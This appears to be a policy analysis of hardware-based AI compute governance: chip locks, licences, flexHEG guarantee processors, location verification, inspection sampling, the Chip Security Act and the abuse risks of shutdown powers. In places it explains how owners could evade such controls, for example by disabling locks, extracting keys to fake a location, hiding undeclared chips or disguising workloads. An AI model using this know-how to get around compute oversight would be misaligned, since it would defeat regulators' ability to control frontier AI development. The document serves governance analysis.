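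The certificate covers one model. It can't rule out that the developer trained a larger one on chips without guarantee processors, so the regulator also needs location checks or some other way to find such chips.

### Turning evidence into a limit

A guarantee processor that controls the path to the chip could enforce the limit by itself, refusing to pass more data once the count reached 10²⁶. Regulators could also enforce rules through the per-chip lock by making each renewal depend on evidence, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. For example, the operator could send in its certificates at the end of each month, and the regulator would check them before signing the next month's licences. If the evidence was missing or showed a violation, the chips would stop when their current licences ran out.

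This could work with weaker hardware, because the lock only has to recognise a valid licence, while people and software elsewhere examine the evidence. But it acts late, so a company with 20,000 H100s that broke the rules just after a monthly renewal could perform another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP before its chips stopped. A false alarm could also shut down a law-abiding data centre, so the regulator would have a strong reason to allow time for an appeal before refusing a licence.

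The rules will need to change as AI develops. Under flexHEG, the guarantee processor accepts new rules only if a set number of approved parties have signed them. With five parties, for instance, adjusting the FLOP limit within an agreed range might require three signatures, and replacing the rules completely might require four. The processor checks each signature and counts each party once. If the parties can't agree, the existing rules stay in force, whereas under Buterin's global authorization a single missing signature stops every chip.

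An operator might refuse to install an update it disliked. This doesn't matter much for attestation, because each certificate includes the version of the rules it applies to. For enforcement, each new licence can require a minimum version of the rules, so a chip with outdated rules stops working at its next licence renewal. With three-month licences, an operator could ignore a new rule for up to three months.

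Petrie and Aarne also consider protecting owners with a minimum set of permissions that no update could remove, perhaps allowing chips to run at reduced speed whatever the parties decided. The right minimum would be hard to choose. And if someone found a security flaw in this fallback mode, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation.

### Trade secrets and missing prototypes

Companies may fear that a system able to check their work could also leak it. The guarantee processor can address much of this concern by examining the logs inside the data centre and releasing only a signed result. For rules too vague to write as code, Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running on secure local hardware could read the logs. Where people have to inspect the logs, a developer could hand them over only after a delay, when they contain fewer current secrets, or only after an accident,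 as with an aircraft's flight recorder. Delaying inspection protects secrets, but inspectors then discover violations late.

External probes raise a privacy problem. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals such as magnetic fields to recover the structure and parameters of neural networks. An inspector's probe might therefore collect much more than whether a chip is training. Their classifier worked almost as well when they kept only one measurement in 256, so a regulator might reduce this risk by requiring slower probes that record less. Nobody has yet shown how slow a probe must be to protect the model.

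The objection that flexHEG is unproven is harder to answer, because nobody has built the complete system. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power, but the declared compute graph is still a research project. They estimate that creating the language for describing operations and the system for checking them would take about 20 person-years, and that writing checks for particular rules would take at least 14 more. Ansari also says on-chip metering needs further research.

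They reply that useful parts could be deployed sooner. Software developed for TEEs could later run on guarantee processors, and Nvidia already sells racks that can attest to the programs they load. A government could start by requiring TEE records from the companies it regulates, and reserve the more demanding claims for hardware that has withstood attempts to break it.

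## Building the hardware and checking that every chip has it

Buterin's weekly permission is a simple rule, but enforcing it against the owner's wishes requires hardware that nobody has built. The chip would need protected memory, a clock that keeps time while the chip is in storage, and a tamper-responsive casing. A monthly report of how long each customer used each chip contains far more information, but cloud companies already have the records for it.

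### How ready the parts are

Ansari gave each of the 20 mechanisms in the April 2026 taxonomy one of four readiness grades. The grades are adapted from technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale engineers use to track a technology from idea to routine use. "Currently deployable" mechanisms (levels 7–9) have working prototypes or production systems. "Near-term" mechanisms (4–6) need engineering but no basic research. "Requires R&D" (2–3) covers plausible ideas with no working prototype, and "speculative" (1) covers ideas that nobody has a clear way to build. Ansari based the ratings on published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

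| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Currently deployable | Chips that developers own themselves |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Labour, and no continuous view |
| Chip registry | Near-term | A secure way to identify each chip |
| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term | A network of trusted servers |
| Cluster limits in outside equipment | Near-term | Training methods that need less bandwidth |
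| Off-switches | Requires R&D | A working prototype |
| FLOP metering on the chip | Requires R&D | Protection against the chip's owner |
| Workload attestation with TEEs | Requires R&D | Coverage of whole clusters |
| Cluster limits built into chips | Speculative | No such chip exists |
| Control shared by several parties | Speculative | Key management, and what to do when one party doesn't answer |

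The taxonomy has no entry for a global authorization. The nearest match combines an off-switch with shared control, but the "speculative" rating for shared control is probably too harsh for Buterin's scheme. Ansari was rating proposals in which several governments must approve each large training run before it starts, which raises questions about delays and missing replies. Under a weekly permission, nobody waits for approval of a particular run, and Buterin's scheme already specifies that chips stop if a signature is missing. A chip can easily check three signatures instead of one, so the hard part is the lock itself.

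The attestation rating already looks dated. Ansari gave it mainly because Nvidia's protected mode didn't cover several chips at once, but Nvidia's newest racks now protect 72 together. The off-switch rating fits Petrie's embedded blocks better than his firmware lock, which relies on features the H100 already has. Both get the same grade under Ansari's rules because neither has a public prototype, but Nvidia could probably produce one for the firmware lock much sooner.

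### Chips already in service

Even once a lock has been designed, the chips already in data centres will not have it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development. The estimate should roughly apply to any lock built into new chips, because it depends little on what the added circuit does.

| Stage | Shortest | Longest |
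|---|---|---|
| Adding the hardware to all leading chip designs | 1 year | 4 years |
| Older chips ceasing to be useful for frontier work | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| Total | 3.7 years | 7.9 years |

The first row is a rough guess. Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, though Petrie and Aarne mention sources that put a major change at three years from design to rollout. The second row comes from Epoch AI's data on how quickly new generations of Nvidia chips overtake old ones, and that period would lengthen if growth in computing power slowed. The count starts when manufacturers begin serious work, so if they had all begun in December 2026, locked chips would overtake older ones between the summer of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for deployment by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the rest of the decade. Ansari cites another estimate of 18 months to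 4 years for development and 4 more years for wide deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in all.

However, displaced chips still exist. If the world's computing power doubles every year and nobody scraps anything, chips without locks still provide 15% of it after 2.7 years and 7% after 3.9. Locking 99% of computing power takes 6.6 years, or 7.6 to 10.6 including the design work. Waiting for old chips to become obsolete is a poor plan for anyone who expects to need the switch within five years.

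A firmware update is the fastest alternative, because a manufacturer can send it to chips already in use. But the owner has to install it, and rollback protection can't block the old version until the update has raised the minimum version the chip accepts. An inspector could check the firmware version by retrieving a signed record of it from each known chip.

A retrofit adds separately made parts to existing servers. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging a guarantee processor into a spare slot, or replacing the network card or the small controller that manages the server. Other companies could make these parts, and governments could fit them to older chips in countries that can't buy new ones. However, an attacker can separate an added part from the chip more easily than they can remove a circuit inside it, so the part and the chip would both need a protective enclosure. A plug-in device that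 only takes measurements can't stop anyone from using the chip, but a replacement network card could at least cut the chip off from its cluster.

The labour looks manageable. If 20 million chips needed a retrofit, each server held eight, and one technician needed two hours per server, the job would take 5 million hours, or a year's work for about 2,500 people. Cost may decide whether owners cooperate. Petrie and Aarne guess that flexHEG hardware could add 1–2% to the cost of a data centre before owners found it a significant burden, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level political support.

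### What inspectors have to establish

Inspectors may have to confirm up to four things: that every chip has its lock or meter and nobody has tampered with it, that owners have declared all their chips, that owners have linked chips only in approved groups, and that the chips are doing the work their owners claim.

| Design | Device present and intact | All chips declared | Clusters match approvals | Workloads match claims |
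|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global authorization | Yes | Yes, above all chips without locks | No | No |
| Per-chip licence | Yes | Yes, above all chips without locks | No | Only if renewal depends on evidence |
| Cluster cap | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Usage reporting | Yes, for the meter | Yes | No | Only the totals |
| Workload attestation | Yes, for the signing hardware | Yes | Only if the claim concerns cluster size | Yes |

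A global authorization doesn't need the last two checks. Inspectors don't have to trace cables, count FLOP or tell training from inference, so they don't have to deal with a classifier's false alarms or with workloads disguised to fool it. They also have no reason to look at anyone's code.

Inspectors still have to check the locks, which is hard because a chip with a disabled lock behaves exactly like one with a working lock until a pause begins. Per-chip licences give inspectors an earlier clue, because a registered chip that stops requesting licences while its server still draws full power is suspicious. Under the global scheme with a week counter or a clock, chips don't request licences, so inspectors don't get this clue. An inspector could test a chip by withholding its weekly message and seeing whether it stops within seven days. A worldwide practice pause would reveal faulty locks but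 catch few dishonest owners, because they could switch off their unlocked chips until it ended.

Undeclared chips are less of a problem for the two designs that stop chips, because a hidden chip with a working lock still stops when its permission runs out. For these designs, inspectors need declarations mainly to find chips that never had a lock and to choose chips for testing. Reporting and attestation depend much more on declarations, because a hidden chip with a perfect meter can train a model for months if nobody knows to ask for its records.

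### How many chips to inspect

Nobody could open and test ten million chips, but a random sample can reveal large-scale cheating. If a share *p* of the declared chips has altered locks, and inspectors choose *n* chips at random and recognise every alteration, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% gives the number of inspections:

| Share of chips altered | Altered chips among 10 million | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
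|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 29,956 |

The number of inspections depends on the share of chips altered and hardly at all on the total, so for the same share, checking ten million chips takes about as many inspections as checking one million. The middle row matters most because 10,000 chips is the scale of unauthorized use that Petrie's off-switch is meant to prevent.

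These figures are for the whole world. Suppose 100 companies own 100,000 chips each, and one of them alters 1,000. That is 1% of its own chips but only 0.01% of the total, so testing 299 chips spread across all the companies would have a 3% chance of finding an altered one. Inspectors would need to test 299 chips at every company, or 29,900 altogether. If a team could test 20 chips a day, six teams could finish in a year.

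If inspectors recognise an altered chip only half the time, they need 598 inspections instead of 299. If a cheater alters whole servers of eight chips, testing all eight in one server reveals little more than testing one, so the 299 chips should come from different servers. Inspectors must also choose the chips themselves and give almost no warning, or the owner could swap in unaltered ones.

### Chips that nobody has declared

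Suppose a country declares a million chips with intact locks and hides another 100,000 without locks. Inspectors could test every declared chip and find nothing wrong. Because they choose which chips to test from the declared list, they would never select a hidden one.

Finding hidden chips requires different evidence, starting at the factories. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen plants could make the most advanced classes of chip in 2023. A registry could assign each AI chip an ID at the factory and record each time it is sold, moved or scrapped. Subtracting the chips that owners have declared or destroyed from the number made would show how many are missing. The registry would need to be very accurate, because if factories had made ten million chips, a 1% error could hide 100,000, enough for a large cluster. Inspectors would also have to watch chips being destroyed, since an owner could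 report working chips as scrap.

A registry based on the output of Taiwanese, South Korean and American companies would miss chips made in China. Ansari cites one assessment that China remains generations behind in important parts of chipmaking and another that its recent chips approach parity with Western designs. To cover Chinese-made chips, a global authorization needs China to build the lock into them and open its factories to inspectors, while a US licensing scheme for exported chips could start without either step.

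Electricity use and heat can also help reveal undeclared data centres. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, and Ansari lists infrared imaging as a way to detect the heat. But heat and power alone can't distinguish AI from weather simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises a false alarm. An owner could also spread the chips over many small sites, though that would make it harder to train one model on them.

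### Smuggling to China

The US government has already tried to keep track of AI chips under its export controls, with poor results. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) estimated that tens of thousands of chips are smuggled past the controls each year. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in early December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes the problem to supply chains that run through many countries and to the very limited resources of BIS, the bureau that enforces the controls.

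Ansari also quotes an assessment that the diversion is "relatively small and insignificant". Tens of thousands of chips may well be a small share of world production, but they could still matter a great deal. A data centre with 20,000 smuggled H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about two weeks. The same chips would also be a useful reserve during a global pause if they had no locks.

### Checking location by signal delay

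A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends a chip a nonce (a random number used only once), the chip signs it with its private key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, couldn't answer a server there in less than 30 milliseconds. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Replies to several servers narrow down the chip's position.

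The check fails if the owner extracts the private key and gives it to a computer near the server, so the check depends on the same protected circuits as a lock. It is cheap, though. Ansari cites a study by Brass and Aarne, which estimates that a software version with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre, says location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building, so inspectors couldn't use it to confirm which chips share a cluster.

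Companies already use location tracking. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google tracks the AI chips in its data centres for security. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, estimates location from server data and signal delays. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out its chips) outside the United States. It gave no starting date, according to Voltgrid News. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, that BIS audits use its records, and that Nvidia also checks customers' sites after delivery.

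This is a real change for a company that had opposed tighter controls, but 100,000 chips would fill only one large cluster. A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it, since a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them. New Commerce Department rules on remote access target countries like Malaysia, and Nvidia plans to apply them worldwide, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

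### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version days later. Reuters reported that the House bill would give the Commerce Department six months to write rules requiring location technology.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its text. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to, or transferred within, foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for diversion, as far as practicable and with techniques feasible at the time. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Commerce would choose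 from options that include a location signal from the chip and periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site, and would need to require only one.

Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects to the year's delay. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. That objection is sound, since predictable visits would invalidate the sampling calculations. But the wording doesn't rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could still require them.

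The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more optimistic in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026), which covers the same interview, adds Foster's remark that they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster has an interest in making the bill sound practical, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad supports his account.

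The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that working prototypes of location checks already run on H100s. It also objects to the trade associations' demand that the technology first be proven "at a global deployment scale", because nobody can test it at that scale without deploying it. The objection is fair for tracking software, where a failure produces a wrong location that someone can investigate, but it would be weaker for a compulsory lock, where a fault could shut down data centres.

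The Act would require tracking, which is a much weaker measure than a lock, and the committee's text covers only chips abroad. A global authorization would also need this information about chips inside the United States, including those of the government and its military contractors.

In July congressional leaders moved to attach the Act and two other China-related chip bills to the annual defence bill, a step Beijing condemned as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave what Faisal describes as the last approval the measures needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances look good, but as of 4 December the final text was still to come.

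## Who could abuse each design

A government that can stop or inspect AI chips for safety reasons could also do so to win a trade dispute or weaken an enemy. There are four main kinds of abuse. Selective denial means refusing permission to one company or country while letting others keep running their chips. Extortion means threatening a shutdown to get something unrelated to safety. Surveillance means using the checks to learn more about chip owners than the rules require. Finally, a criminal could steal the signing keys, or a government could capture them by taking control of the people who hold them.

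| Design | Selective denial | Extortion | Surveillance | Stolen or captured keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global authorization | Hard, if all chips accept one public message | Any required signatory can threaten everyone | Very little, since chips send nothing | A thief with all the keys can restart every chip |
| Per-chip licence | Easy, because the authorizer can refuse any owner | The authorizer can threaten one owner at a time | Requests show how many chips an owner runs | A thief can license smuggled chips |
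| Cluster cap | Possible if new groups need approval | Weak, because existing groups keep running | Requests for approval reveal the network plan | A thief can approve oversized clusters |
| Usage reporting | None directly | Officials can threaten to leak or punish | The main danger | Forged reports can hide a training run or incriminate a rival |
| Workload attestation | None, unless permission depends on it | Weak, for the same reason | Depends on how much each certificate reveals | Forged certificates can hide a violation |

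Under both kinds of lock, a signature can only let chips run. A thief who copies the keys could therefore restart chips during a pause, but couldn't send a command to stop them. To stop them, an attacker would have to destroy a key or keep the signatories from signing until the current permissions expired. Under Buterin's scheme, disrupting one of the three signatories for a little over a week could be enough.

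Reports and certificates can't stop a chip. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that an agreement based only on verification adds little to a government's power, because owners always know what they are proving and can refuse an illegal demand. This is an advantage over a lock, but a smaller one if owners who refuse lose their next licence.

### Whether identical signatures prevent favouritism

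Because Buterin's weekly signatures are identical for every chip, the signers cannot authorize some chips with working locks and deny others, provided that the chips also require proof that the signatures were published and nobody changes how the lock works.

Whoever controls the firmware might be able to issue an update that makes each chip check its identity number against a list and stop if it finds a match. The signature would still be identical for all chips, but a manufacturer could then switch off a single company's chips. Rollback protection, which normally stops owners from removing the lock, would also stop them from removing the list. A government could order a manufacturer in its territory to issue such an update, perhaps in secret.

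A tool's purpose can change quickly. Nvidia announced its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their own chips, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Less than a year later, the company said it would make the tool compulsory for newer cloud companies abroad.

One defence is to put the lock's rules in fixed circuits that no update can alter, but then nobody can repair a flaw. Another is to require every signatory to approve each update. Aarne and Petrie also describe a "ratchet", under which rules can only become more permissive. The simplest version lets owners refuse updates, since they would then install only those that gave them more freedom. But owners could also refuse a repair that closed a loophole.

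### Military exemptions and unlocked chips

Buterin expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, along with companies that work closely with them. He prefers a hardware lock to a legal shutdown order partly because he thinks exemptions are harder to add to hardware.

Armies would have a strong reason to want an exemption from the lock. Aarne and Petrie point out that if a country's military consists largely of AI systems, whoever controls those systems has de facto control of the country. An army that ran on locked chips would depend every week on three outside bodies, any of which could disable it. Buterin's condition that at least one signatory must have no military affiliation doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't restrict who uses the chips.

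Buterin is partly right, although a government could still order unlocked chips for its army. A president could add an exemption to a legal order on the day of the shutdown, whereas unlocked chips have to be bought or altered beforehand, which gives inspectors a chance to find them. But if the original agreement allows armies to have unlocked chips, inspectors would have no violation to find. Preventing military exemptions therefore depends on governments agreeing to lock military chips and allow inspections, and identical signatures can't secure that agreement.

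Unlocked chips also make extortion more attractive. Normally a signatory that refuses to sign stops its own country's chips too, which gives it a reason not to carry out its threat. Suppose three blocs own 40%, 40% and 20% of the world's chips, and the smallest has secretly unlocked a quarter of its own. If it refuses to sign, it loses three-quarters of its computing power, but the chips it has unlocked, 5% of the world's total, are then almost the only ones running.

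Aarne and Petrie consider a similar case, in which a state unlocks its own chips and then blocks updates that other states' chips need. They think this possibility alone could make an agreement unacceptable to major powers. A state with its own chip factories can also make unlocked chips during a long stoppage while others wait. No state yet has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could deliberately keep it that way.

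### How many signatures to require

Requiring every signatory's approval makes a pause easy to start, but it also lets any one of them stop the world's chips for a bad reason. Suppose each of three signatories has a 1% chance per year of refusing abusively, and they decide independently. If chips need all three signatures, one refusal stops them:

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3% per year

If chips need only two of the three, at least two signatories must refuse:

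3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03% per year

Suppose a real emergency occurs, and each signatory has an 80% chance of correctly refusing to sign. The chance of a pause is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%, if chips need all three signatures. It is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³, or about 90%, if they need two. The table also includes a rule under which one signature is enough.

| Signatures chips need | Abusive stop, per year | Pause in a real emergency | Keys a thief needs to restart chips |
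|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3% | 99% | 3 |
| Any two | 0.03% | 90% | 2 |
| Any one | 0.0001% | 51% | 1 |

Requiring two signatures instead of three makes an abusive stop about 100 times less likely. The chance of at least one abusive stop over ten years would fall from 26% to 0.3%. But the world would fail to pause in one emergency out of ten, instead of one in 125.

The better rule depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a real emergency has a 1% chance of occurring each year, requiring all three signatures is better only if failing to pause would do more than about 31 times as much harm as an abusive stop. Someone who expects an emergency to threaten human extinction would easily accept that failing to pause is that much worse, but someone who thinks most alarms will be false would not.

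These figures also assume that the signatories are independent, which is doubtful for international bodies that depend on the same governments for money and staff. If two of the three always act together, the two-signature rule gives a 1% yearly chance of an abusive stop, more than 30 times the earlier figure, and only an 80% chance of a pause in an emergency. Placing all three headquarters in one country would be worse, since its government could pressure all of them at once.

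The calculation also leaves out successful extortion. If a signatory threatens to withhold its signature and the others give in, the chips never stop, so the 3% doesn't include the abuse.

Aarne and Petrie reduce this danger by separating two decisions in flexHEG. Every major state or bloc would have to approve a new rule, but a majority, or even a single member, could extend the current rules before they expired. A state could then block changes without shutting down everyone's chips. But a state might publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signing key inside a protected processor that numbers every signature and will not sign two conflicting versions, though they leave the details to further research.

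They also consider weighted voting. If a new rule needs seven votes out of ten, a state needs four to block it. (Their general formula, *n* − *k*, gives three, which is one too few.) A state with fewer votes would be at risk even if every rule applied equally to all chips, because the other states could pass a rule that slowed a type of chip or AI model used mainly in that state. The other states might do this to punish it or to make it share its technology.

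One could also consider the power to block everything desirable. Aarne and Petrie present the argument that if AI development could threaten all of humanity, it should go ahead only with the consent of all major parties. Such a veto is easier to accept for research chips than for chips that run hospital software, and they suggest limiting it to research chips if hardware can separate the two.

### China, Nvidia and the alleged backdoors

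Suspicion that a foreign government can switch off AI chips has already caused a diplomatic dispute. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. Fortune (2025) reported that officials demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to fall just below the limits in US export rules.

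According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*, the regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's products contained mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Earlier that year, Reuters had reported that Representative Bill Foster wanted rules to stop chips without a proper export licence from starting up.

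Nvidia replied publicly in August that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and never should. It called such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and listed equipment that uses its processors, including MRI machines, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. It also rejected the comparison with tools that find or erase a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use them.

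A scheme that covered only industrial-scale AI hardware would exclude much of the equipment on Nvidia's list. The company's point about consent is stronger, since a compulsory lock is useful only if the owner can't turn it off. But Nvidia's denial couldn't settle the dispute, because a company hiding a backdoor would also deny having one.

Another American proposal, a draft of the Chip Security Act, did not go as far as Foster's. It avoided compulsory kill switches and prohibited features that could disable chips without due process, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the US think tank CSIS. That might reassure an American cloud company, but a Chinese buyer would still have to trust American officials to follow the rule.

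### Open designs and hidden flaws

Suspicious governments could examine a public design. Aarne and Petrie mention OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs for the security circuits that check a chip's firmware, as possible starting points.

A designer can hide a weakness even in a published design. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They recommend that rival states design the most sensitive parts together and justify every choice, so that an odd one would stand out. They consider this especially important for the protective casing, which is harder to check mathematically than software.

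If the rivals can't work together, each could supply its own security processor for every device. Both processors would do the same calculation, and the device would lock if their results differed. The security hardware might then add 10% to the cost of a chip instead of 5%. A backdoor in one processor couldn't permit forbidden work, because the other processor's result would differ. But either side could still build in a fault that made its processor give wrong results on command, which would lock the device.

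### Who would control licences

Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because it creates a single point of leverage that many states will find unacceptable. The history of the H20 supports this. Lawfare recounts that the Trump administration announced a ban on selling the chip to China in April 2025, reversed the decision a few months later, and in December said it would allow sales of the much more powerful H200. Those decisions concerned new sales, but if the chips had needed American licences to run, a similar change of policy could have shut down machines that Chinese companies had already bought.

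Allies have similar worries. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) quote a complaint by France's AI Commission that the 2023 US executive order on AI would "contribute to reinforcing American dominance" by slowing development abroad. That order mainly required reports, so a licence that could stop French data centres would presumably meet more resistance.

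The usual reply is to share control. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip could accept a licence signed by any one of several major states, so that all of them would have to refuse before an owner lost the use of its chips. This protects well against selective denial. But a smuggler would need only one friendly government to sign, and in the three-signatory example a real emergency would lead to a pause only about half the time. Small countries would still have no signature of their own, though Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of them could share one.

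Ansari notes that nobody has designed such shared authority in detail, though Aarne and Petrie have worked out some of the voting rules. They don't explain how states would choose the signatories or replace one that became corrupt.

### Privacy and local checking

Companies also have to trust the people who check their chips. Bernabei and colleagues ask who would verify compliance, how they would protect the information, and whether collecting it would violate privacy or expose trade secrets. They compare this to a 2016 dispute in which the FBI demanded Apple's help to get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the demand in court, but before the hearing the FBI hired someone else to break into the phone, so the legal question remained open.

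One proposal recommends that chips collect only limited information, such as whether a training run exceeds a threshold. That is sensible, but it also suggests taking snapshots of a model's parameters, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Local checking, as in flexHEG, is safer because only a yes or no leaves the data centre.

With local enforcement, chips would block forbidden work themselves. Aarne and Petrie think most AI computing might then eventually need no tracking or inspection. They acknowledge that inspectors would still have to look for tampering, and that a chip often can't detect whether someone will use its results to do harm. Owners would have more privacy, but whoever writes the rules would gain direct control over what chips can do, leaving owners less free to disobey an unjust rule.

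Others think the fear of surveillance is exaggerated. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Its "Plan A" would register and inspect chip factories, buyers and data centres, and would eventually let either country halt the chips. Scott Alexander defends the plan in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares it to the American rules for medicines such as Xanax, which make factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections but which most people barely notice. He also points out that in January 2026 the US government required chipmakers to check their customers' identities and security, with little public protest.

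The comparison works well for paperwork and inspections but less well for the power to halt chips, since no foreign government can remotely close an American pharmacy. In the voting example's terms, Plan A requires permission from both signatories, which gives a 2% yearly chance of an abusive stop and a 96% chance of a pause in an emergency.

Rival countries could use inspections to spy on each other. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Plan A isn't really "trustless", because each country must still trust the inspectors and the monitoring hardware, and trust the other side not to use inspections for spying. A global authorization needs fewer intrusive checks than Plan A, but inspectors looking for missing locks would still have to enter sensitive sites.

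### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies gain influence over their regulator and use the rules against competitors. More granular designs give them more rules to influence. If a regulator capped clusters at 72 chips, for instance, Nvidia could keep selling its 72-chip racks while a rival with a 100-chip system would have to redesign it. A large AI company could similarly support a training limit just above the size of its latest model. Aarne and Petrie consider the possibility that a multinational company might have enough bargaining power to obtain a vote on the rules.

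A global stop is harder to exploit in this way because it interrupts the leading company's services along with everyone else's. A pause on training alone would be more attractive to the leader, which could keep selling its existing model while competitors were unable to catch up.

Open designs and shared control help somewhat, since competitors can examine the lock and no single government writes the rules, but a group of governments could still favour the companies they all depend on. Plan A would require AI companies to publish their algorithms, which is meant to spread power, but it would also ban the training of new models whose parameters anyone can download. Alexander admits that a less idealistic government could pass the ban and leave out the publication requirement.

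### Equal limits or American control

Buterin prefers equal limits over the American-led plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, because he thinks that plan could combine the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power. He also criticizes export controls because they are based on the assumption that your own side is trustworthy and the other isn't.

The two approaches would give control of the locks to different people. If the United States controlled them, it could decide whose chips ran, and it would almost certainly exempt its own army. It could also act faster because it wouldn't need China's agreement. Equal limits would require that agreement, and if every chip stopped, the United States would lose the most computing power because it has the most chips.

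Aschenbrenner also doubts that an agreement between rivals would last, because each side could gain by cheating. Aarne and Petrie answer with a simple model. Suppose a country values keeping the agreement at 1, winning a race at 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If cheating first gives it a 75% chance of winning, and the race has a probability *c* of ending in catastrophe, then cheating is worth:

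0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − *c*)

This is less than 1 when *c* is above about 11%, so a government that takes the danger seriously should keep the agreement. But the result is sensitive to the assumptions. If winning is worth 2, the risk of catastrophe has to exceed 33%.

Hardware locks could also make an agreement less stable than verification alone would. If one country secretly learns to unlock its chips, the others can't simply resume work when they find out, because their own chips are still locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification without locks would probably give a cheater a smaller lead, provided verification was enough to control the original danger.

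### Whether an Off Switch reduces authoritarian risk

Supporters of an internationally coordinated Off Switch argue that it is less likely to lead to tyranny than other ways of stopping dangerous AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate four possible futures for the risk of "bad lock-in", in which harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship. They rate the risk as medium for the Off Switch and Halt, and high for a US national project, which they base partly on Aschenbrenner's ideas.

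This supports a narrower claim than advocates sometimes make. Barnett and Scher give the same medium rating to light regulation and to a world in which countries slow one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. They therefore judge the Off Switch better on this point than American dominance but no better than the other two. They prefer it mainly because they rate its risks of war and of losing control of AI as low. These ratings are their opinions, and they openly favour a halt.

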